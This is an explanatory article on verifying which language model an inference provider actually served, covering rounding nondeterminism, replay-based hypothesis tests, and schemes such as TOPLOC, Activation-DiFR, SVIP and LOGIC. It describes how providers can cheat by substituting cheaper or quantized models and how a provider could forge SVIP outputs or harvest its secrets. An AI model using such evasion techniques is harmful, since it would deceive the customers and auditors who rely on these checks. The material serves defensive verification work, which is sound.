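# Verifying which model a provider served when inference is nondeterministic

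## Why does rerunning a request not show which model answered it?

Inference verification means checking that an answer came from the language model and settings that the provider named. Customers need this check because few of them run large models themselves. They send requests to a provider, which runs the model on its own hardware, and pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) they send or receive. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such services, describes the interface that returns the answer as the customer's only way to see what the provider served and charged.

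Much of the work on verification concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download and host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers on the AI Ping platform in late 2025, 23 of which sold DeepSeek-V3/R1. All 23 used the same model name, but their speed, context length and numerical precision could differ. Because the weights are public, a suspicious customer, or an auditor acting for one, can keep a trusted copy of the model and compare the provider's service with it. Whoever makes this comparison is called the verifier.

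### What a provider can save

A provider that charges the going rate for a named model keeps any money it saves on generating the tokens. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists the high cost of running large models and the pressure to start answering quickly as motives for serving a smaller or compressed variant.

The crudest way for a provider to save money is to serve a different model, such as a smaller or older one from the same family. A subtler way is quantization, which stores the same model's weights with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the provider needs less memory and moves less data for every token. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) identifies quantization as the cheat that matters for cost when the weights stay nominally the same. A provider can also quantize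 the KV cache, which stores intermediate attention values and grows with every token of a conversation, to serve more customers on one machine. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds pruning, which deletes parts of the network such as whole layers, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the large one.

A provider may substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that answers each request with a cheaper model with probability ρ and with the right model otherwise. A small ρ still saves money and leaves most answers unchanged.

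Some deviations look more like faulty engineering than greed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verification schemes, cites two examples. When Moonshot AI compared outside hosts of its Kimi K2 model with a reference implementation, some reached only 61–72% similarity on coarse statistics about how the model called software tools. Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its own service had for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being selected. A verification scheme can detect deviations like these but cannot reveal the provider's motive.

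What the customer is owed takes some care to define. Zhou and colleagues write M\* for the model in the contract and S for whatever actually serves the request, and they require for every request x that

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

where D measures the distance between the two distributions of possible answers. They add that the bill must match the tokens used. Most of the difficulty sits in ε. If it could be zero, checking would be simple.

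### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token of the text so far enters the model as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers transforms that vector step by step. The vector that a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden state. From the final hidden state the model computes the logits, one score ℓ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

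p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)/T), summing over all tokens j.

T is the temperature. Raising it flattens the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Before the draw, the server usually narrows the list with two filters. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The server then picks one of the remaining tokens at random, using a pseudorandom generator whose starting number is the sampling seed. At temperature 0, the server skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

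The computation has two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the prompt, and the hardware can do this in parallel because all the prompt's tokens are already available. Decode generates the answer one token at a time. Each step needs the previous token, so the server must run through all the layers again for every new one. Ong and colleagues note that decode time is spent waiting for data to move from the GPU's main memory to its processing units. Smaller weights therefore make a service faster.

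### Why honest runs differ

Sending the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the texts does not show which model answered. At ordinary temperatures, the two runs draw different random numbers, so the same model can produce different texts. Temperature 0 removes this randomness, but the texts can still differ because computers round when they add, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition.

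Most providers compute in 16-bit formats such as bf16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The machine rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078125. If 1.0 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1.0 again. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same total for these three numbers.

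Each entry of a hidden state is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the partial results. Several ordinary features of a service change how the GPU splits the sum.

The serving batch, meaning the requests that a server processes together, varies from minute to minute. When the batch is small, the software cuts each long sum into more pieces to keep the GPU's cores busy, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes that common explanation with an experiment in which the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one GPU, gives the same bits every time. On this account, a server that received exactly the same set of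 requests would return exactly the same answers. But each customer's request is processed alongside other customers' requests, and the customer neither controls nor sees how many there are.

Results also differ between GPU types, which *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces to two causes. Software libraries use different routines (kernels) for the same multiplication on different chips, and the specialised multiplication units in each generation of NVIDIA chips round their internal sums in ways that NVIDIA does not document. A provider may also split each layer across several GPUs (tensor parallelism). Each GPU then holds a partial sum, and the number of GPUs determines how the partial sums combine. Attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones, also has several implementations that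 divide their sums differently.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and each expert may have a limit on how many tokens it can process at once. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the other requests in the batch can therefore influence which experts process a token. A different choice of experts changes the computation itself, not just its rounding.

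All these effects are small at any one token. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the top token in bf16 typically varied across hardware setups with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. This can change which token greedy decoding picks when the top two are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead. In one of their examples, a run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding wrote "know" in the first answer and "have" in the second, and the model then continued from two different texts.

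Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server with a changing batch, generating 512 output tokens per request. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, they agreed for close to zero tokens before differing again for most requests.

### How large the differences are

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

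Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The results below are for bf16 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length | Problems with diverging answers | Average position of first difference |
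|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 100% | token 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens | 100% | token 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 100% | token 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens | 53% | token 22 |

The top two rows are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and so have more chances to diverge. The 9-point figure calls for a little caution because, with only 30 problems, one answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The texts diverged on this larger benchmark too, where 99.6% of that model's answers differed across the 12 configurations. In 32-bit arithmetic the figure fell to 5.8%, but this roughly doubles memory use and computing time, which few providers would accept.

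Commercial providers can also return different answers to identical requests. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) reports a test of eight open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Each model labeled sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers. The labels were fully reproducible on the researchers' own machines.

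A mismatch between two texts therefore does not prove that the provider altered the model. A match is also weak evidence that the provider left it unchanged, because a mildly altered model often writes the same text. Karvonen and colleagues report that under minor misconfigurations, more than 95% of tokens often still agree with the trusted setup.

### Removing the noise, or tolerating it

Batch-invariant kernels perform the additions in a fixed order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, a verifier whose hardware and software match the provider's can rerun a request once and require an exact match. Different chips still add and round differently, so a verifier using different hardware needs a test that tolerates small differences.

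Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt with its batch-invariant kernels. The widely used inference engine SGLang now has a deterministic mode, but it is off by default, probably because it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed determinism, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

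Newer methods reduce the differences caused by hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes adding numbers in a fixed tree order, which gives the same bits however many GPUs share a layer. Cooper and colleagues obtained identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA chips from a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but they do not guarantee this for attention, normalization or sampling. A provider would also have to adopt the slower kernels for the verifier's benefit. A dishonest provider has no reason to do that, and an honest one may not want to pay for it.

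The usual remedy is replay. The verifier appends the provider's tokens to the prompt, instead of generating its own answer, and runs the trusted model over the whole sequence in a single prefill pass. This takes less computing time than generating the text did. At token 400, the trusted model works from the provider's first 399 tokens, so one flipped token no longer makes the two computations continue from different text.

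In the Feynman example, suppose the provider returned "New York City" where the trusted model would have written "Queens". A verifier comparing the texts would find hundreds of mismatched tokens. In a replay, the verifier instead checks how the trusted model scored the two continuations at token 103. If the scores are nearly tied, rounding explains the choice. If the provider's token scored much lower, rounding does not explain it, and the verifier has some evidence of a different model or different settings. From token 104 on, both computations again use the same preceding text.

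Replayed values can still differ slightly from the provider's, even on identical machines, because the provider computes them in decode, the verifier recomputes them in prefill, and many attention kernels split their sums differently in the two phases. Rounding errors in the KV cache also carry over into later tokens, although Ong and colleagues found that this growth stays moderate. Schemes differ in what they compare after the replay (hidden states, the highest log-probabilities, or the token that a known sampling seed should have produced), but all of them need a threshold for how much difference to accept.

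### A test with two kinds of error

Karvonen and colleagues state that decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the provider followed the agreed specification (weights, precision, temperature, filters, seed) and that any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise. The alternative, H₁, is that the provider departed from it in some way. For each token the verifier computes a score s that grows with the discrepancy. It then combines the scores of n tokens, the token sample, for instance by averaging:

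S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, and the verifier flags the sample if S > τ.

To calibrate the threshold τ, the verifier collects scores from honest runs on trusted hardware and sets τ near the edge of the range of those scores.

Such a test can mistakenly flag an honest run or pass a dishonest one. Its false positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. Raising τ lowers this rate but lets more substitutions through. Even at a rate of 1%, a customer who tests an honest provider on a thousand separate samples should expect about ten false positives.

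The choice of honest runs for calibration matters just as much. *API-TAIL* calls the null hypothesis composite because "honest" covers many legitimate ways of serving one model. It warns that an audit against a single reference setup will mistake some of them for substitution. Pooling runs from several GPU types and configurations protects honest providers, but it also widens the range of scores that count as normal, so a small enough cheat can fall within it.

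Researchers compare tests without fixing τ by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three honest samples score 1, 2 and 4, and three dishonest ones score 3, 5 and 6. The dishonest sample scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A test no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

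In this example, the AUC is 0.89, but a threshold that catches all three dishonest samples also flags one of the three honest ones. No provider would accept that rate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, and the tables in this field usually rescale the result so that 0.5 again means chance. Measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of honest samples. The result also depends on the number of tokens, n. The same test can score near 0.5 on ten tokens and near 1 on a thousand, so an AUC is hard to interpret without knowing n.

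## How can a hash of hidden states tolerate rounding differences?

A replay gives the verifier the trusted model's hidden states for the provider's answer. To measure how far these are from the provider's hidden states, the verifier also needs data from the provider's computation. The provider could send its hidden states in full, but they are large. In Llama 3.1 8B, each one has 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 8,192 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. A practical scheme needs a much shorter fingerprint that still lets the verifier judge whether two hidden states are close.

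### Why an ordinary hash fails

A cryptographic hash function is the usual tool for making long data short. SHA-256, for instance, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash.

These properties suit data that must match exactly. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on machines around the world, sent 62 gigabytes of weights to outside contributors. Each contributor's machine computed the SHA-256 hash of the weights it had received and discarded them if the hash differed from the published one, as it would if even a single bit were wrong.

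The provider and the verifier round differently, so their hidden states normally differ in some bits even when both run the same model. If even the last bit of one number differs, the two cryptographic hashes look unrelated, just as they would if the provider had run another model. The verifier cannot tell from the hashes how large the difference is, so it would reject nearly every honest run.

If both parties round every number to a coarse grid before hashing, most small differences disappear, but numbers near the boundary between two grid cells can still round differently. If two runs differ by 1% of a cell's width, each number has about a 1% chance of landing in different cells. The hashes match only if every number lands in the same cell in both runs. The chance of this is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, for 128 numbers and practically zero for 4,096. A wider grid makes honest providers fail less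 often but also hides more of the changes the verifier is looking for.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

A locality-sensitive hash has the opposite aim to a cryptographic one: similar inputs should get the same hash. Formally, it is a family of functions from which the user draws one, h, at random. For a distance R, a factor c > 1 and probabilities p₁ > p₂, any two inputs a and b must satisfy two conditions:

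- if d(a, b) ≤ R, then h(a) = h(b) with probability at least p₁;
- if d(a, b) ≥ cR, then h(a) = h(b) with probability at most p₂.

For single numbers, shifting the grid by a random amount turns it into such a family. Two numbers a distance d apart then share a cell of width w with probability 1 − d/w, or never if d is larger than w. One match is weak evidence of similarity, so programs that search for near-duplicate documents compute many hashes of each document and count how many agree.

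TOPLOC (Ong et al., ICML 2025) also relies on counting agreements. The provider's fingerprint encodes 128 numbers from its hidden states. The verifier reads numbers back from the fingerprint and measures how much they differ from its own. Ong and colleagues call this locality-sensitive hashing, although it does not quite fit the definition above because the verifier never checks whether two hashes are equal.

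### Exponents and mantissas

TOPLOC measures the difference in two parts, which follow from the way computers store numbers. Of a bf16 number's 16 bits, one holds the sign, eight the exponent E and seven the mantissa M. For ordinary numbers, its value is

± (1 + M/128) × 2^(E − 127).

For example, 3.140625 has E = 128 and M = 73, because (1 + 73/128) × 2 = 3.140625. Raising M by one changes a number by 0.4% to 0.8%, while raising E by one doubles it. A difference in exponents therefore usually means a large discrepancy, while a difference in mantissas usually means a small one.

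An exception occurs at each power of two, where neighbouring numbers have different exponents. The largest bf16 number below 4 is 3.984375, with E = 128 and M = 127, while 4 has E = 129 and M = 0. For this reason alone, a fair test has to allow a few exponent mismatches.

### Why TOPLOC keeps only the largest values

Each number in a hidden state is a sum of many positive and negative terms. Where the terms largely cancel, the result is small but the rounding errors made along the way remain. Suppose that a running total reaches about 100. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart there, so one rounding can shift the total by up to 0.25. If the final result is also about 100, this is an error of a quarter of a percent, half a mantissa step. If later terms cancel nearly everything and the true result is 0.3, the same error can turn it into 0.05, and the exponent changes by three. (Many chips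 keep the running total in 32 bits and round only the result. The errors are then smaller, but small results still suffer most in proportion.)

Ong and colleagues use this cancellation argument to justify keeping only the largest values. They tested it over 2,000 queries by counting how many exponents differed, first among the 128 largest values of a hidden state and then among all 4,096.

| Values compared | Exponent mismatches | Share | Average per query |
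|---|---|---|---|
| 128 largest | 1,307 of 256,000 | 0.5% | 0.65 |
| All 4,096 | 696,845 of 8,192,000 | 8.5% | 348 |

The largest 3% of values account for only 0.2% of the mismatches, which is good evidence that large activations are stable under rounding. It also suggests that a test on all 4,096 values would have to tolerate hundreds of exponent mismatches per token, which would give a dishonest provider considerable leeway to substitute another model.

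A test that ignores the small values would miss a change that affected only them. Quantizing a model's weights or swapping the model is unlikely to have such a limited effect, because both change the terms of nearly every sum. Whether the large values change enough to detect depends on the substitution and has to be determined by experiment.

### How the provider builds the fingerprint

The provider works with the final hidden state of each token, which depends on every layer, so an altered weight anywhere in the stack can affect it. The provider makes one fingerprint for every 32 new tokens, in four steps:

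1. It joins the 32 hidden states into a single list. For Llama 3.1 8B this list has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
2. It selects the 128 largest values and notes their positions in the list, called indices.
3. It finds a modulus m such that the 128 indices all leave different remainders when divided by m.
4. It computes the polynomial that passes through the 128 points (remainder, value), and sends m and the polynomial's coefficients.

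Step 2 keeps 0.1% of the numbers, while the selection in the 2,000-query count keeps 3%. By the cancellation argument, the values that pass this stricter selection should be at least as stable.

The polynomial serves as a compact lookup table. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 128 passes through 128 points with different horizontal coordinates, and its 128 coefficients take 256 bytes. Listing the 128 pairs of indices and values would take 528 bytes, because an index between 0 and 131,071 takes 17 bits and a value takes 16. The coefficients therefore take the same space as the values alone.

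TOPLOC computes its degree-127 polynomial with modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Every coefficient is then a whole number that fits in two bytes, and every calculation is exact. With ordinary arithmetic, the coefficients would be unwieldy fractions with rounding errors of their own, making the polynomial useless in practice. The value at each point is the 16-bit pattern of the bf16 number, read as a whole number, so 3.140625 becomes 16,457.

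Step 3 is needed because an index can exceed 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. Reducing the indices modulo m makes them fit, but two of them may then leave the same remainder, and a polynomial cannot take two different values at one point. The same requirement appears in the interpolation formula. If xⱼ are the remainders and vⱼ the values, the polynomial is

P(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ × Π (x − xₗ)/(xⱼ − xₗ), with the product over all l ≠ j.

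The formula divides by the differences between remainders, so none of those differences can be zero. In modular arithmetic, dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. Two numbers are inverses if their product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. If the modulus is prime, every non-zero number has an inverse.

In the example output of Ong and colleagues' software library, every fingerprint begins with the modulus 65,497. This number is prime and large enough for the values, since no finite bf16 number has a bit pattern, read as an integer, above 65,407. If the 128 largest values sat at random positions, two of their indices would share a remainder under this modulus in about 6% of fingerprints, and the provider would have to choose another modulus for those.

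### A small example

Suppose a model has hidden states of only 40 numbers and one fingerprint covers three tokens, so the positions run from 0 to 119. The fingerprint keeps the three largest values. To avoid binary, this example writes each value as two decimal digits, the exponent followed by the mantissa. The provider finds 75 at position 2, 73 at position 98 and 63 at position 103.

The provider might try 101 as the modulus, but positions 2 and 103 both leave remainder 2. With 97, the three positions leave remainders 2, 1 and 6. The polynomial must therefore pass through (2, 75), (1, 73) and (6, 63). One of the divisions in the formula is by 6 − 1 = 5, which means multiplying by 39, because 5 × 39 = 195 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. The result is

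P(x) = 69 + 5x + 96x² (mod 97).

At x = 1 this gives 170, which leaves remainder 73, as required. The provider sends the four numbers 97, 69, 5 and 96. The message does not include the positions 2, 98 and 103.

The verifier replays the answer, finds the three largest values in its own hidden states and evaluates P at their positions. The table shows two possible outcomes. In the first, the provider ran the right model and the values differ only by rounding. In the second, it ran another model, so most of the verifier's largest values are at different positions.

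| Provider's run | Position in the replay | Verifier's value | Value from P | Exponents | Mantissa difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98 | 74 | 73 | agree | 1 |
| Honest | 2 | 75 | 75 | agree | 0 |
| Honest | 103 | 61 | 63 | agree | 2 |
| Other model | 2 | 71 | 75 | agree | 4 |
| Other model | 30 | 66 | 95 | differ | not counted |
| Other model | 40 | 64 | 27 | differ | not counted |

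The polynomial gives a value at every position, including those the provider never used. At positions 30 and 40, this value is arbitrary. In the real scheme, an exponent has eight bits, so an arbitrary value has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching the verifier's exponent. The exponent count therefore reflects both whether the large values are in the same places and whether they are about the same size.

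### How the verifier reaches a verdict

The real check works the same way with 128 positions per fingerprint. After the prefill pass, the verifier takes the 128 largest values from its own hidden states for the same 32 tokens, reduces their indices modulo m and evaluates the polynomial at each. It then computes three numbers and compares them with the thresholds that Ong and colleagues set for bf16:

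| Measurement | Threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent mismatches | 38 | 30% of the 128 positions |
| Mean mantissa difference | 10 steps | values off by 4–8% on average |
| Median mantissa difference | 8 steps | the typical value off by 3–6% |

The fingerprint fails if any measurement exceeds its threshold. Mantissa differences are measured only where the exponents agree, because mantissas aren't comparable elsewhere. A few large errors affect the mean but not the median, while a run in which most values are slightly off can fail on the median even if its mean is acceptable.

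The limit of 38 mismatches is far above the average of 0.65 in the 2,000-query count, but some slack is necessary. The 128th and 129th largest values may be almost equal, so a small rounding difference can swap them and change which positions are on the list of the 128 largest. The verifier then evaluates the polynomial at a position the provider left out, gets an arbitrary value and almost always counts a mismatch, even though the two hidden states are nearly identical.

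The published library demonstrates the effect of a small distortion. It builds fingerprints from random numbers, keeping four values in each instead of 128, then multiplies all the numbers by 1.01 and checks them against the original fingerprints. All the exponents still match, and the mean mantissa difference is between 1 and 2 steps, about what a 1% change should produce. By the same reasoning, a uniform error of 4% or 5% would bring a run close to the limits.

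The library returns the measurements, and the user must decide whether they pass and how to treat a long answer, which has many fingerprints. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 32. If an honest fingerprint fails one time in 1,000 and failures are independent, a verifier that rejects an answer when any fingerprint fails will reject about 3% of honest answers of this length.

### Where the thresholds came from

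Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected altered models, prompts and precision with 100% accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they tabulated the errors of honest and altered runs, chose thresholds of 38, 10 and 8 from those tables, and then reported accuracy on the same error statistics. Whenever the honest and altered runs in a table don't overlap, some threshold will separate them perfectly.

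The tables show that the groups were separable for the models, prompts and GPUs in the experiments, but not how often an honest run from a new setup would fail the check. Measuring that requires fixing the thresholds first and then collecting new runs. Even if none of 2,000 independent honest runs failed, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below about 0.15%.

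A verifier using TOPLOC on another model should therefore start from the published thresholds and calibrate them on honest runs of that model. The rounding noise depends on the number of layers, the number format and the software, and the cancellation argument does not imply a specific limit of 38.

### Size and running costs

A fingerprint for 32 tokens contains a 2-byte modulus and 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, for a total of 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The raw hidden states would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, which is 1,016 times as much and accounts for the thousandfold saving that Ong and colleagues report. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the provider sends about 8 kilobytes instead of 8 megabytes. The reduction would be greater for a model with longer hidden states, because the fingerprint has 128 coefficients regardless of hidden-state length.

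In measurements by Ong and colleagues, the provider takes 0.26 milliseconds per token to commit, meaning to compute the fingerprint. They report 81 milliseconds for validation, which is not a per-token figure. At 81 milliseconds per token, validation would usually take longer than generating the answer, whereas the software's documentation describes it as up to 100 times faster than the original inference.

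TOPLOC's checks are quick because they use prefill, but the verifier still needs the full model in memory and a GPU able to run it, so a customer could not run the checks on a laptop.

### TOPLOC in distributed runs

Several of TOPLOC's inventors work at Prime Intellect, which needed the scheme for its own training runs. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at problems, and the trainer updates the weights according to which attempts succeed. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect gave this work to outside contributors with many kinds of GPUs. They had the same incentive to cheat as a commercial provider.

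Each contributor's software computed TOPLOC fingerprints while it generated text, which reduced throughput by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues limited the overhead by processing the hidden states every 32 tokens, instead of storing them for the whole answer, and by doing this on the CPU while the GPU generated the next tokens.

Trusted validators replayed a random selection of the submitted work, which typically took less than a minute. In the run with shorter answers, this was a small part of the about 22 minutes between delivering new weights and receiving enough verified answers for the next training step. If a file failed, the network rejected it, penalised the contributor and removed the machine from the pool.

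Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced TOPLOC v2, which extends the scheme to models too large for one machine. Prime Intellect splits such a model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Each contributor runs one stage and passes its hidden states to the next. The validator first checks only the output of the last stage. If this passes, the validator accepts every contributor's work, because an error in an earlier stage should have carried through to the end. If it fails, the validator replays the stages one at a time, finds the first whose output is wrong and penalises only that contributor. TOPLOC v2 also checks the random draws used to choose each token, which the original could not do.

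The SYNTHETIC-2 run produced four million answers on 1,253 GPUs, ranging from consumer cards to data-centre machines. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), checking typically took 25 times less work than repeating the inference. This figure is a more useful guide than the "up to 100 times" in the documentation because it comes from practical use across several models.

Prime Intellect also reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties in four million answers. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. The company treats all 37 penalties as mistakes without explaining how it knew that the contributors were honest. If validators checked only a random sample of the answers, as they did for INTELLECT-2, the rate per check was higher. For example, it was about 0.01% if they checked one answer in ten. Since the release mentions no attempts at cheating,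 the run provides evidence only about false accusations, not about how many cheats TOPLOC v2 would have missed.

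## What do random projections and top log-probabilities offer instead?

TOPLOC shortens hidden states by keeping only the largest values. A random projection uses all the values. It multiplies each one by a random weight, adds up the products, and repeats this a few times with new weights. These sums form the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues based their Activation-DiFR scheme on this idea. Other schemes compress hidden states with a trained network, or compare the model's output probabilities instead.

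### Activation-DiFR

The provider and the verifier each generate the same matrix P from a shared seed, which is separate from the sampling seed. P has k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the hidden state and k is much smaller (for example, k = 8 and D = 4,096). Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so no number in the fingerprint duplicates information in another.

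For each token it logs, the provider multiplies its hidden state a by the matrix and sends the k numbers in f = Pa. The verifier replays the answer, obtains its own hidden state b and computes g = Pb. The score for the token is the straight-line distance between the two fingerprints:

d = √((f₁ − g₁)² + (f₂ − g₂)² + … + (fₖ − gₖ)²).

The verifier then averages d over the token sample and compares the average with a threshold.

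In a small example, each hidden state has four numbers and each fingerprint has two. The rows of P are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), and the verifier's hidden state is (5, −1, 2, 4). The first row gives ½ × (5 − 1 − 2 − 4) = −1 and the second gives ½ × (5 + 1 + 2 − 4) = 2, so the verifier's fingerprint is (−1, 2). The table compares it with the fingerprints of three possible providers.

| Provider's run | Hidden state | Fingerprint | Distance between hidden states | Distance between fingerprints |
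|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (5.1, −1, 2.1, 4) | (−1, 2.1) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Altered model | (6, 0, 2, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Altered model, unlucky case | (6, 0, 3, 5) | (−1, 2) | 2.00 | 0 |

In the unlucky case, every number is too high by 1. Each row of P has two positive and two negative weights, so the errors cancel and the fingerprint stays the same. Any projection to fewer dimensions misses errors in some directions. Because the weights are random, the error from a given substitution is unlikely to lie in one of those directions, and the substitution would go undetected only if this happened at token after token.

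By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a projection can map a set of points from a high-dimensional space into one with far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. For N points and a tolerance ε, the required number of dimensions grows like log(N)/ε² and does not depend on the original dimension D. A random projection achieves this with high probability after rescaling by a constant factor to offset the overall shrinking of distances.

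The lemma supports the general idea but does not guarantee much for a fingerprint of eight numbers. To keep all the squared distances among 1,000 points within 10%, a standard form of the bound requires about 5,900 dimensions, which is more than the hidden state has. But the verifier only needs a reasonable estimate of one average distance. For a single token, the squared distance has a relative error of about √(2/k), or 50% when k is 8. Averaged over 100 tokens whose errors point in different directions, the relative error falls to about 5%.

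The projection can also include the small values that TOPLOC leaves out, because a rounding error of 0.25 changes the projection by the same amount whether the original value is 0.3 or 100.

With k = 8 and D = 4,096, the provider performs only 32,768 extra multiplications per token, compared with about eight billion to run Llama 3.1 8B. The practical obstacle is that the provider must modify its inference software to extract the hidden states.

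### SVIP and the trained proxy task

An earlier approach used a trained network to compress the hidden states. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) describes a protocol of this kind, which relies on a platform that connects customers with small providers and trains the networks for both.

The provider feeds its hidden states for the prompt into a small network, which reduces them to 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes per request. The customer runs another small network that uses these numbers to predict a label. The label is a list of 128 numbers, which the customer also computes directly from the prompt. The platform trains the prediction only on hidden states from the claimed model, so a close match between the predicted and computed labels is evidence that the provider ran that model. The customer never has to run the model to check this.

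If a provider could compute the label itself, it could search for 1,024 numbers that produce the label without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against an unprotected version. In the full protocol, the label also depends on a secret that the platform gives to the customer. The provider receives only an encoded form of the secret.

Sun and colleagues report that SVIP rejected 3.0–4.4% of honest requests, depending on the model. They had set the threshold to reject 5% of honest requests in calibration, which largely determines this rate. SVIP accepted at most 2.4% of requests served by a substitute. But the substitutes were easy to detect, because models of up to 7 billion parameters stood in for models of 13 to 70 billion. A quantized copy of the right model would be much closer to the original.

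Ong and colleagues object that SVIP depends on a trusted third party to retrain it, and that a provider can collect secrets by posing as a customer. Sun and colleagues tested such an attack. An attacker with 200,000 pairs of secrets and their encoded forms could recover 12–40% of new secrets, and one with a million pairs could recover 60–92%. To counter this, they propose changing the secret every 400 to 600 requests and retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

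TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR use fixed formulas instead of trained networks. They need no secret labels and work on a new model without training, although the verifier still has to calibrate a threshold. In exchange, the verifier must run the full model.

### LOGIC and the top log-probabilities

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. Common inference engines can return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens through their standard interfaces, so a scheme that compares them needs no changes to the engine. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes such a scheme for Inference.net, a company whose network has included up to 10,000 GPUs owned by outside operators.

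For every generated token, the provider returns the 20 most likely tokens and their log-probabilities, rounded to the nearest 0.001 and compressed. The verifier picks ten random positions in the answer and recomputes the top 20 at each. It keeps the tokens that appear in both lists and pools their log-probabilities across the ten positions, which gives two samples of up to 200 numbers, one from the provider and one from the verifier.

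Singh counts the work as ten single-token passes. This leaves out the prefill of the preceding text, which the verifier still has to do once.

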